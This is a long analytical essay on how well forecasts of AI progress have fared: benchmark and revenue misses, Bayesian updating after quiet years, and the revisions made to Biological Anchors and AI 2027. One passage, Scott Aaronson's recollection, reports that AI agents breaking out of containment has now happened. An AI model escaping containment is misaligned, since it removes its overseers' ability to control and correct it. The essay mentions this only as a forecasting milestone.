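Suppose a benchmark score that used to rise by 8 points a year starts rising by 16. Someone who thinks either rate equally likely to continue might forecast a rise of 12, which would be 4 points too low if the fast trend held and 4 too high if the old one returned. That is a sensible compromise for a single forecast, but the same trend drives many benchmarks, so a forecaster who compromises on all of them will be too low on all of them if the fast trend holds. Todd also says he gave too little weight to the possibility of progress speeding up again.

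His second mistake concerned scores that grow by multiplication. For such a score, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. A 4% score that gains two points every six months will reach 12% in two years, but one that doubles every six months will reach 64%. Doubling must slow as the score nears 100%, so extrapolating it can also produce forecasts that are too high. The AI Digest readers may have made this error on SWE-bench Verified, where some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

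Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. He predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected about three. His prediction seemed on track in October.

### Late on benchmarks, early on society?

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. If he is right, forecasts should tend to be too slow on benchmarks and too fast on AI's effects on the economy and society.

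The first half mostly holds. Of the table's six forecasts of test scores and mathematical achievements, all but the one for SWE-bench Verified were too slow. The second half holds up poorly, because revenue and AI's use at work also grew faster than forecasters expected. The AI Digest survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but that doesn't fully explain the miss. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, and growth at the top of the range many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold that year, to $30.4 billion. Even the *AI 2027* scenario's figure for the leading company's revenue in September 2026 was too low.

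The revenue figures are somewhat uncertain. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when customers buy AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. It also notes that growth may have slowed during 2026. Even so, a forecast of $90 billion for December was too low, since the two companies had passed that figure by the summer.

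The forecasts that were too fast concern changes that needed regulators, professions or whole populations to act differently, whereas people can buy a chatbot subscription in a minute. Khosla expected technology to replace doctors, and the AI Digest readers expected the public to start worrying. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, hoped in 2015 that his eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption fits this pattern much better than a simple split between benchmarks and the economy does.

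But different people made the two kinds of error. Most of the forecasts that were too slow are medians from panels, while Khosla and Urmson, whose forecasts were too fast, were enthusiasts speaking for themselves about technology they had invested in or were building. Panels have not usually overestimated economic change. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

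Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is fairer. The AI Digest readers were close on most benchmarks, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. In the 2022 tournament, people who underestimated AI were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. So they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen and carbon removal to advance too quickly, and progress in both depended on building new plants.

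Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 suggest a similar division within AI's abilities. In January she chose an easier task and a harder one in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance for the harder one. When she scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence, AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in making videos and organising events. AI got a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, but she had found no clear case of an AI planning a child's birthday party by itself, and planning a wedding was far off. Overall she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she predicted. She added that she had picked some tasks because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

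*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted faster progress than any of these panels and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, investment had exceeded his already huge forecast, and his prediction that models would beat college graduates at knowledge work was on track. He was wrong that open-source models would fade. In mid-2026 the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading companies' models. He also sketched AI revenue reaching about $100 billion a year around now. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in the summer, but neither has done so alone.

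His clearest error was underestimating how fast AI would spread, at least among the people who build it. The record suggests that forecasters have underestimated the speed of change where a computer can check the work or a customer can simply pay for it. They seem to have overestimated it where someone had to build plants, change regulations or win over the public, but there are too few of these cases to be confident.

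### Why the record is weaker than it looks

Many of the questions are closely related, so one mistake can produce several wrong forecasts. Better language models improved all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, so the forecasters' one large mistake about language models counted four times. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four results would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about one in 500, but those figures would be valid only if the results were independent. The later misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench and the Millennium problems also share a cause, since reinforcement learning works especially well on mathematics and code.

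People also grade some forecasts before they are due, and these early reviews will find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey avoid this problem because Epoch AI graded them at the end of the year they covered. The errors there were much smaller, with two forecasts close to exact, two too low and one too high. The early misses on mathematics are still too large to dismiss. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is right about mathematics and revenue, but less certain as a general rule.

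For AGI forecasts, the bias is in the opposite direction. Until everyone agrees that AGI exists, a forecast can only be proven wrong by being too early, as a forecast of 2020 was. This is partly why lists of failed AI predictions contain so many false alarms. Their compilers also choose what to include, and they have no reason to record correct predictions on a site called The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions.

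Doubters' errors are harder to collect because they seldom wrote down a date or a probability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his sceptical colleagues did name the signs that would change their minds, including AI agents that break out of containment and AI that solves Millennium problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says both have now happened, and complains that some people respond by naming a new sign. His account is a recollection, so nobody can score it as a forecast. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus was more specific. Todd reports that Marcus called a July 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

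Vague terms spoil other forecasts. LEAP asked experts which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, the world would most closely resemble in 2030, and on average they gave the rapid one a 23% chance. *Introducing LEAP* presented this as the chance of the rapid scenario happening, in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the world could fall well short of that scenario and still resemble it more than the moderate one. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the slow scenario was also too ambitious, since it involved more progress on household robots than an optimistic Wall Street analyst expects. Experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no closer option to choose.

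Question wording can also shift a survey's results by decades, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI academics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Such a bias should have made the 2054 median earlier, so the late date is more striking.

The most important forecasts are still open. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is a few months away. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

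Good short-term forecasters disagree about such questions. In the AI Digest survey, people with timelines beyond 2030 were slightly more accurate than those with shorter ones, but the difference could easily be chance. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risks. Someone can forecast next year's FrontierMath score correctly and still be badly wrong about whether a takeoff will follow.

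## How to change a forecast that was wrong

A forecaster whose prediction has failed can change it too little or too much. Bayesian updating is the standard way to get the amount right. The forecaster estimates how likely the new evidence was under each hypothesis, then shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it more likely. The arithmetic is easy, and most disagreements are about the likelihoods.

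Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster considers two possibilities. In the fast world, the software feedback loop works and takeoff has a 50% chance of starting each year until it does. In the normal world, AI changes the economy over decades and takeoff has only a 3% chance each year. The forecaster gives the fast world 40% and the normal world 60%, so the chance that takeoff starts in 2027 is

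0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.218, or about 22%.

Then 2027 passes without a takeoff. A quiet year had a 50% chance in the fast world and a 97% chance in the normal one, so the probability of the fast world becomes

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.97) = 0.26.

A second year without a takeoff lowers it to 15%. The chance of takeoff in the coming year also falls, from 22% to 15% and then to 10%.

### What a quiet year is worth

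Another forecaster is sure that takeoff is coming and predicts its date with a single bell curve, centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of 18 months. Each year without takeoff raises this forecaster's probability of takeoff in the next year.

| Start of | Fast world (two-world forecaster) | Takeoff that year (two-world forecaster) | Takeoff that year (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
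| 2027 | 40% | 22% | 7% |
| 2028, if 2027 was quiet | 26% | 15% | 18% |
| 2029, after two quiet years | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| 2030, after three quiet years | 8% | 7% | 50% |

The bell curve suits events that are known to be coming. A baby who is a week overdue is more likely to arrive tomorrow than one who isn't due for a month. But the curve assigns no probability to takeoff never happening, so years without takeoff can't lower the forecaster's confidence that it will eventually happen. Five years without takeoff had only a 9% chance under the original curve, yet after them, at the start of 2032, this forecaster would give a 75% chance of takeoff within the year.

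A more sensible forecast would keep the normal world at 60% and use the bell curve for the timing inside the fast world. The first quiet year then lowers the probability of the fast world only from 40% to 39%, because the bell curve puts little chance on takeoff in 2027. After four quiet years it is down to 16%. The chance of takeoff in the coming year rises from 5% in 2027 to 16% in 2030, then starts to fall. So a forecaster can reasonably barely change their forecast after a quiet 2027, provided they said beforehand that takeoff in the fast world would probably not come until about 2030.

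If the most likely year passes without the predicted event, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. Even in the first version of the example, where 2027 is the most likely single year, the forecaster gave a 78% chance that it would be quiet. Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, puts the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at around 20% and argues that its failure to arrive would not discredit the field. That is right for anyone who gave its arrival a 20% chance, but the failure would count much more against someone who gave it 95%.

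Real disagreements can be hard to settle this way. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure were 50% and a listener initially trusted the two men equally. If 2029 came without an explosion, the listener should favour Erdil's view by only about 62 to 38. If an explosion did occur by then, the listener should favour Kokotajlo's by about 71 to 29.

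A median can make a small change in a forecast look very large. In the two-world example, the forecaster's median date for takeoff moves from 2033 to 2041 after one quiet year. Most of the early probability came from the fast world, so once that world becomes less likely, it takes many more years at 3% to reach 50%. The chance of takeoff by the end of 2030 falls from 44% to 29%, which is a fairer measure of the change.

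### Signs that come before the event

Forecasters don't have to wait for a deadline. Suppose an early sign, such as a sharp acceleration of progress at one AI company, has a 60% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 10% chance in the normal one. Starting again from 40%, if the sign appears, the probability of the fast world becomes

(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.80.

If the sign doesn't appear, the probability of the fast world falls to 23%, slightly lower than after a quiet year. A good leading indicator therefore provides more evidence than a deadline, and sooner.

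How much an acceleration should change the forecast depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose the company had also bought many more chips for experiments, and this made an acceleration 30% likely even in the normal world. Seeing one would then raise the probability of the fast world to only 57%. The acceleration could be just as real as it would be without the extra chips, but it would justify a much smaller revision. Tadepalli's point about experimental compute applies to METR's finding at Anthropic in roughly this way.

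The two forecasters still disagree after more evidence comes in. If a quiet year follows the sign, and the sign doesn't change the chance of takeoff within either world, the forecaster who had reached 80% lowers the estimate to 67%, and the one who had reached 57% lowers it to 41%, almost exactly the starting point.

People also misjudge an indicator when they misunderstand what it measures. A main contributor to the time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), warned against several misreadings, such as thinking that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can work alone for eight hours.

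The same indicator can rightly move two people in opposite directions. In the forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptic called METR's graph one of the few things that had moved them towards shorter timelines. A commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027* replied that the graph had moved him slightly the other way, because he had expected faster progress. When asked what would change their mind, the sceptic named new insights from AI and METR's results holding up. In 2026 they added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the post. It helps to name in advance what would change your mind, because afterwards almost anything can seem to be what you expected.

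### Finding the assumption that failed

Before changing a date, a forecaster should work out which part of the forecast was wrong. Suppose someone expects AI to reach a milestone in four years because it is 40 points away on some index and gains 10 points a year. After one year it has gained only 5. If a new data centre opened late and progress is now back to normal, the remaining 35 points will take three and a half years, and the milestone will arrive six months late. If progress has slowed permanently to 5 points a year, the remaining points will take seven years, and the milestone will arrive four years late. If the index had instead gained 10 points but AI was less useful than expected at that score, the forecast rate was right, but the milestone was more than 40 points away.

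Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put AGI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the forecast's error to one input, the speed of algorithmic progress. Replacing the whole method because its date was wrong would have thrown away inputs that were nearly right.

Davidson followed this approach when he revised his views on an intelligence explosion after METR's report. He split the software loop into three links: more capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only a little about the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only at larger scales. He also came to think the third was somewhat stronger than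 he had believed.

Splitting the loop into links makes it easy to see where an objection applies. Someone who thinks extra chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration should revise the first link by less, but this objection gives them no reason to change their view of how long TED-AI would take to spread through the economy.

### Revisions that a forecaster could have predicted

A forecaster should expect, on average, to believe next year what they believe now, a property called conservation of expected evidence. In the example, there is a 22% chance that takeoff starts in 2027, which would raise the probability of the fast world to 92%, and a 78% chance of a quiet year, which would lower it to 26%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 40%, which is the forecaster's present belief.

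Forecasters who can predict that they will be at 60% next year should move to 60% today. A predictable drift is therefore an error, and people make it when they know their forecasts of AI progress have always been too slow but still plan to predict slightly faster progress each time a new model comes out.

But a long run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that anyone made this mistake. The forecaster in the example has a 60% chance of seeing three quiet years in a row and lowering the probability of the fast world each time, from 40% to 26%, 15% and 8%. All three revisions would be correct, because the frequent small decreases offset the rarer large increase that a takeoff would have caused. To show a drift, a critic would have to average the revisions over many questions, including those where the large increase happened.

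The rule applies only to the probability of a fixed claim. A median date can drift predictably, as it did from 2033 to 2041. The chance of takeoff "in the coming year" can too, because that phrase refers to a different year each time.

### A test for beliefs that move too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned a related idea into a test that works without anyone knowing what the right beliefs were. A person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. The test compares two quantities:

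- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- **Uncertainty** is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known.

When a forecaster updates correctly, their expected movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes in their probability, equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 40% has an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so their movement should average 0.24 by the time the question is settled. Suppose that news about AI takes them from 40% to 60%, down to 35%, up to 65% and back to 40%. Their movement is already 0.255, more than they should expect before the answer is known, but they are as uncertain as when they started.

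One such episode could still be bad luck. The paper shows that, on a single question that starts at 50%, a person who updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Even a forecaster who moved 20 points each time would need more than 60 revisions to exceed that. The test therefore can't show that someone who publishes four updates a year is updating incorrectly, so it is more useful for large groups.

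Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 people who made about 593,000 forecasts on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% too much on average. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. They were paid for taking part regardless of accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. In prices from a large sports-betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like noise.

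### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were and reacted too little to strong ones. They were roughly right when a clue made one possibility between 1.5 and 2 times as likely as the other.

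In the example, a quiet year is evidence of about this middling strength, as is the early sign when extra chips could explain it. The unambiguous sign is much stronger, at six to one. By the researchers' estimates, a typical participant would treat it as about four to one and move from 40% to 72% rather than 80%. Most AI news is weaker evidence than any of these. A new benchmark record is often only slightly more likely in a fast world than in a normal one, and people will tend to overreact to it.

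Markets showed the same pattern. In sports betting and in options on the American stock market, the beliefs implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off. In the options data, they moved by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks before the outcome. If forecasters of a takeoff behave like traders, they will change their forecasts too much while it is years away and too slowly when the evidence becomes strong.

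Another common error is to forget what one believed before. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so their views follow the latest evidence. A forecaster who was at 80% after the early sign should fall to 67% after a quiet year. One who forgot everything before the quiet year and started again from even odds would say 34%.

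*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the least skilled either repeated their first answer or made rare, large changes. This fits Augenblick and Rabin's result, because small steps add little movement. A single revision of 20 points counts as 0.04 of movement, but ten steps of 2 points in the same direction count as only 0.004.

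In an experiment described in Scientific American, about half the forecasters, chosen at random, received an hour of training. They then made smaller and more frequent updates than the rest, and were more accurate. The training may have improved their accuracy in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that small steps were the reason.

It is also unclear how well the advice applies to a takeoff. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), forecasts in the best-known tournament of this kind covered at most 549 days. Small updates suit questions where news arrives gradually. But when a single finding is six times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't, a 40% forecast should rise to 80%, and raising it only to 45% is a mistake.

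### The charge of one-sided updating

METR's report in November persuaded many people to shorten their timelines. Tadepalli complains that their updates are "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that they move readily towards a fast takeoff and much less readily away from it. He mentions people who wrote that the report had made them feel physically ill. Anyone who changed their forecast a lot because of METR's report should have moved it back at least slightly when they learned of OpenAI's survey, in which researchers' answers implied a much smaller uplift.

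Unequal steps don't prove that a forecaster is biased. In the example, the early sign moves the forecaster up by 40 points and its absence moves them down by 17, which is correct because the sign has only a 30% chance of appearing. Someone who saw only the jump, and not the smaller steps taken by others who looked for a sign and didn't find it, would wrongly suspect bias. Social media posts are a poor sample for this reason, since someone who has lowered their forecast by two points is unlikely to write about it.

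The charge would be justified if people raised their forecasts when the sign appeared but didn't lower them when it failed to appear. Suppose a forecaster at 40% gives the sign a 30% chance of appearing and says, "If it appears I'll go to 80%, and if it doesn't I'll stay at 40%." The probability-weighted average of those future forecasts is 52%, which is inconsistent with a current forecast of 40%. The forecaster should either be at 52% already or plan to fall to 23% if the sign fails to appear.

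Researchers could use this to test the charge without waiting to see whether a takeoff happens. Before the next measurement of a company's pace of progress, they would ask forecasters how likely each result is and what they would believe after seeing it. If the average of those future beliefs, weighted by those likelihoods, were usually higher than the present belief, Tadepalli would be right. The researchers would then compare the forecasters' planned revisions with the ones they made, because some people might plan to revise downwards but find reasons not to when the time came.

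The published record also allows a weaker test. Lifland and colleagues intend to update their forecasts regularly, and over many fixed questions their revisions should average about zero. Unlike Augenblick and Rabin's main test, this one checks directly for drift. But Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who started at 60% when the correct probability was 50%, and a check of this kind detected the error only about half the time, even with 100 separate questions. Questions about AI share so many causes that 100 of them would give no more evidence than far fewer independent ones.

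Some forecasters have revised in the other direction, or tried to. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists evidence against shorter timelines from the same period as the evidence for them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, argued that a company focused on speeding up its own research would be less likely to cause a takeoff if it was also the one most likely to slow down for safety. It counted this as weak evidence for a slower takeoff. These examples show that not everyone updates in the same direction, but they can't show what most people do.

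A better defence is that most of the checkable errors since 2022 were forecasts that were too slow, and people who find they underestimated AI should revise upwards. That justifies one large revision. If the same people are surprised in the same direction every few months, they are still revising too little, whereas Tadepalli suspects they are revising too much. He has not proved this, and his argument that METR's finding may have another cause is a stronger reason to make a smaller revision.

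### Uncertainty as a reason to expect normality

People also make the opposite mistake, which Astral Codex Ten calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. They notice that a forecast of rapid change rests on doubtful assumptions, conclude that nobody knows what will happen, and go on expecting everything to stay normal. But if nobody knows what will happen, they don't know that everything will stay normal either. If the forecast is wrong, takeoff could come earlier or later than it predicts.

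When a forecaster expects a takeoff to be far off, more uncertainty about the date makes an early one more likely. For example, a bell curve centred on the start of 2045 with a standard deviation of five years gives about a 1 in 400 chance of takeoff between now and the end of 2030. Widening the standard deviation to 15 years raises the chance to about 1 in 15, even after ruling out dates that have already passed.

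For someone who expects a takeoff soon, greater uncertainty has the opposite effect: it lowers the probability of an early one. The bell curve centred on 2030 gives a 74% chance of takeoff by the end of that year. Widening its standard deviation from 18 months to six years cuts this to 37%. Admitting uncertainty should bring the two forecasters closer together, but it doesn't justify either of them adopting the other's view.

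Doubters have a good reason to give the normal world a high starting probability, because most predictions of upheaval fail and most years resemble the one before. The 60% in the example already includes that reason. Doubters would be wrong to count it again by treating every flaw in the case for a fast takeoff as though it reduced the other 40% to zero. Someone who half trusts a model that gives the fast world 40%, and who would have said 20% without it, should say 30%. At 30%, the chance of takeoff in the coming year would still be about 17%.

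## Two forecasts and their revisions: Biological Anchors and AI 2027

A forecast's errors are easiest to explain when the forecaster has published the inputs. Ajeya Cotra published hers in 2020 with Biological Anchors, and the AI Futures Project has published its own since *AI 2027*. Cotra's forecast proved too slow on the inputs that anyone can check. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later through 2025 and earlier through 2026, with the largest change in November.

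### How Biological Anchors reached the 2050s

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she made rough guesses from biology. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches a billion seconds at about age 32, so growing up takes about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed about 10^41. She gave most weight to guesses in between, for which she assumed a neural network about as large as a brain and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need.

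Cotra then projected how much companies would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, and transformative AI becomes affordable in the year this passes the requirement. Weighting the results for all the anchors gave a median in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

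Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked Cotra's forecast against Epoch AI's figures in 2026. The computation available for a training run had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms had become 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her big mistake was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was about 200%.

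If computation had grown as it did but algorithms had improved by only 30% a year, effective compute would have grown by a factor of about 4.7 a year. Over five years, the difference between the two rates of algorithmic progress compounds to a factor of about 65.

The error can make the forecast wrong by more than a decade because spending can't keep growing quickly forever. Suppose spending has levelled off and companies still need a thousand times more effective compute. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years and algorithms improve by 30% a year, they will need about 13 years to get it. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, they will need five.

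Cotra had warned that this input was weak, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her estimate came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, about the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They found that the computation needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year, which is more than twice Cotra's 30%. Language models then improved much faster than image recognition had.

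Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Biological Anchors, had much the same error. With the corrected inputs, it gives a date of about 2030.

### Whether the method could have worked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the Biological Anchors method would fail whatever inputs it used. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. An evolved brain and an engineered AI might need very different resources to do the same work, and a new kind of algorithm could change the AI's requirements by any amount.

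Alexander's corrections don't answer this objection, because they concern how fast effective compute grows, not how much of it transformative AI needs. Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been even roughly tested. OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, roughly twenty times that anchor, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy, though Cotra had given the anchor little weight.

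However, the choice of anchor matters less when effective compute grows quickly. If it grows 10.7 times a year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement changes the date by only about three years. In the slow case above, where spending stays flat and algorithms improve by 30% a year, the same error changes the date by 13 years. So the corrected date of 2030 depends less on biology than the original date did, and more on whether companies can keep buying so much more computation each year.

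Yudkowsky was probably right that we can learn little from brains about what an AI will need. But even without settling that argument, Cotra could have corrected the input that added the most error to her forecast by looking harder at how quickly algorithms were improving.

### A story set in 2027 by people who expected it later

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a company automates its coding, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and the company slows down in one of them. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, though his median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. *Introducing AI 2027* gives another reason for keeping the date, which is that "it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The same post suggests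 treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four fifths of plausible futures would be slower.

The statistical model behind the scenario gave earlier dates than some of the people who built it did. Two versions of the model put a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, in 2027 and 2028. Lifland's median was 2030, because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't noticed. Rival estimates that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the same research were in the early 2030s. By August 2026, Lifland thought his 2030 date looked better than the model's.

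The table gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's published medians for TED-AI. The last column gives their medians for earlier milestones, except where it states a probability. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, TED-AI | Earlier milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Superhuman coder: Lifland 2030 |
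| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| December 2025–January 2026 (new model) | December 2030 | January 2035 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | SAR: Kokotajlo end of 2028. Automated Coder: Halstead 60% by January 2030 |
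| 10 November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | SAR: likely in 2027 (all authors) |

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median to 2033. He cited a METR trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and mistakes that the group had found and corrected in its model.

The model had also drawn outside criticism, most thoroughly in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A central objection was to a curve in which each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from almost any starting point, so data on AI's abilities in 2025 had little influence on the forecast date. Lifland released a revised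 model in June 2025 that addressed some of the objections, but the critic thought most still applied.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The next month the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later. The group attributed a significant part of the change to expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's report from Anthropic contradicted that expectation.

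### Why they moved earlier in 2026

Because *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, its authors could also forecast by measuring how fast events were moving compared with the scenario and assuming that the ratio would hold. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it.

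That 65% combined very different results. By their scoring, revenue had reached about 80% of its predicted level, and it later overtook the prediction. Data centres and benchmark scores also did much to raise the average. But they estimated that the uplift AI gave researchers, which matters most for a software feedback loop, was furthest behind, at only 17% of what they had predicted. The story also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which clearly hadn't happened.

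In April 2026 the forecasters moved their medians for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at his new rate.

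The faster doubling time is better supported because it came from new measurements, while the shorter requirement came from one person's judgement about an impressive model. No measurement shows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the group later said perhaps no finite value would be enough.

For that reason, it added a method in August based on coding uplift. The method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

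Anthropic's surveys suggested a much earlier date. Staff had reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos was unusually far ahead of the trend. If uplift was 4 in April and grew at the adjusted rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in early 2027. Kokotajlo reasonably suspected that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, and he partly deferred to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

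He was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that its members might have favoured inputs that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

### From METR's doubling to 1.7

METR's report appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it implied an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

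METR had measured progress at 1.9 times the old rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Dividing the acceleration multiplicatively gives nearly the same answer, because 1.9^0.8 is also about 1.7.

The uncertainty in METR's numbers matters much more than the choice of arithmetic. METR found a range of 1.3 to 3 plausible, and the same 80% would give 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of that range. Using Tadepalli's lower figure of 44% for AI's share would reduce 1.9 to 1.4.

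In August, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group. Greenblatt's formula for research output roughly explains the low probability. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, an acceleration of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7. Kokotajlo had started from an uplift of 2 in August, and at his doubling time it would not reach 3.7 until about March 2027.

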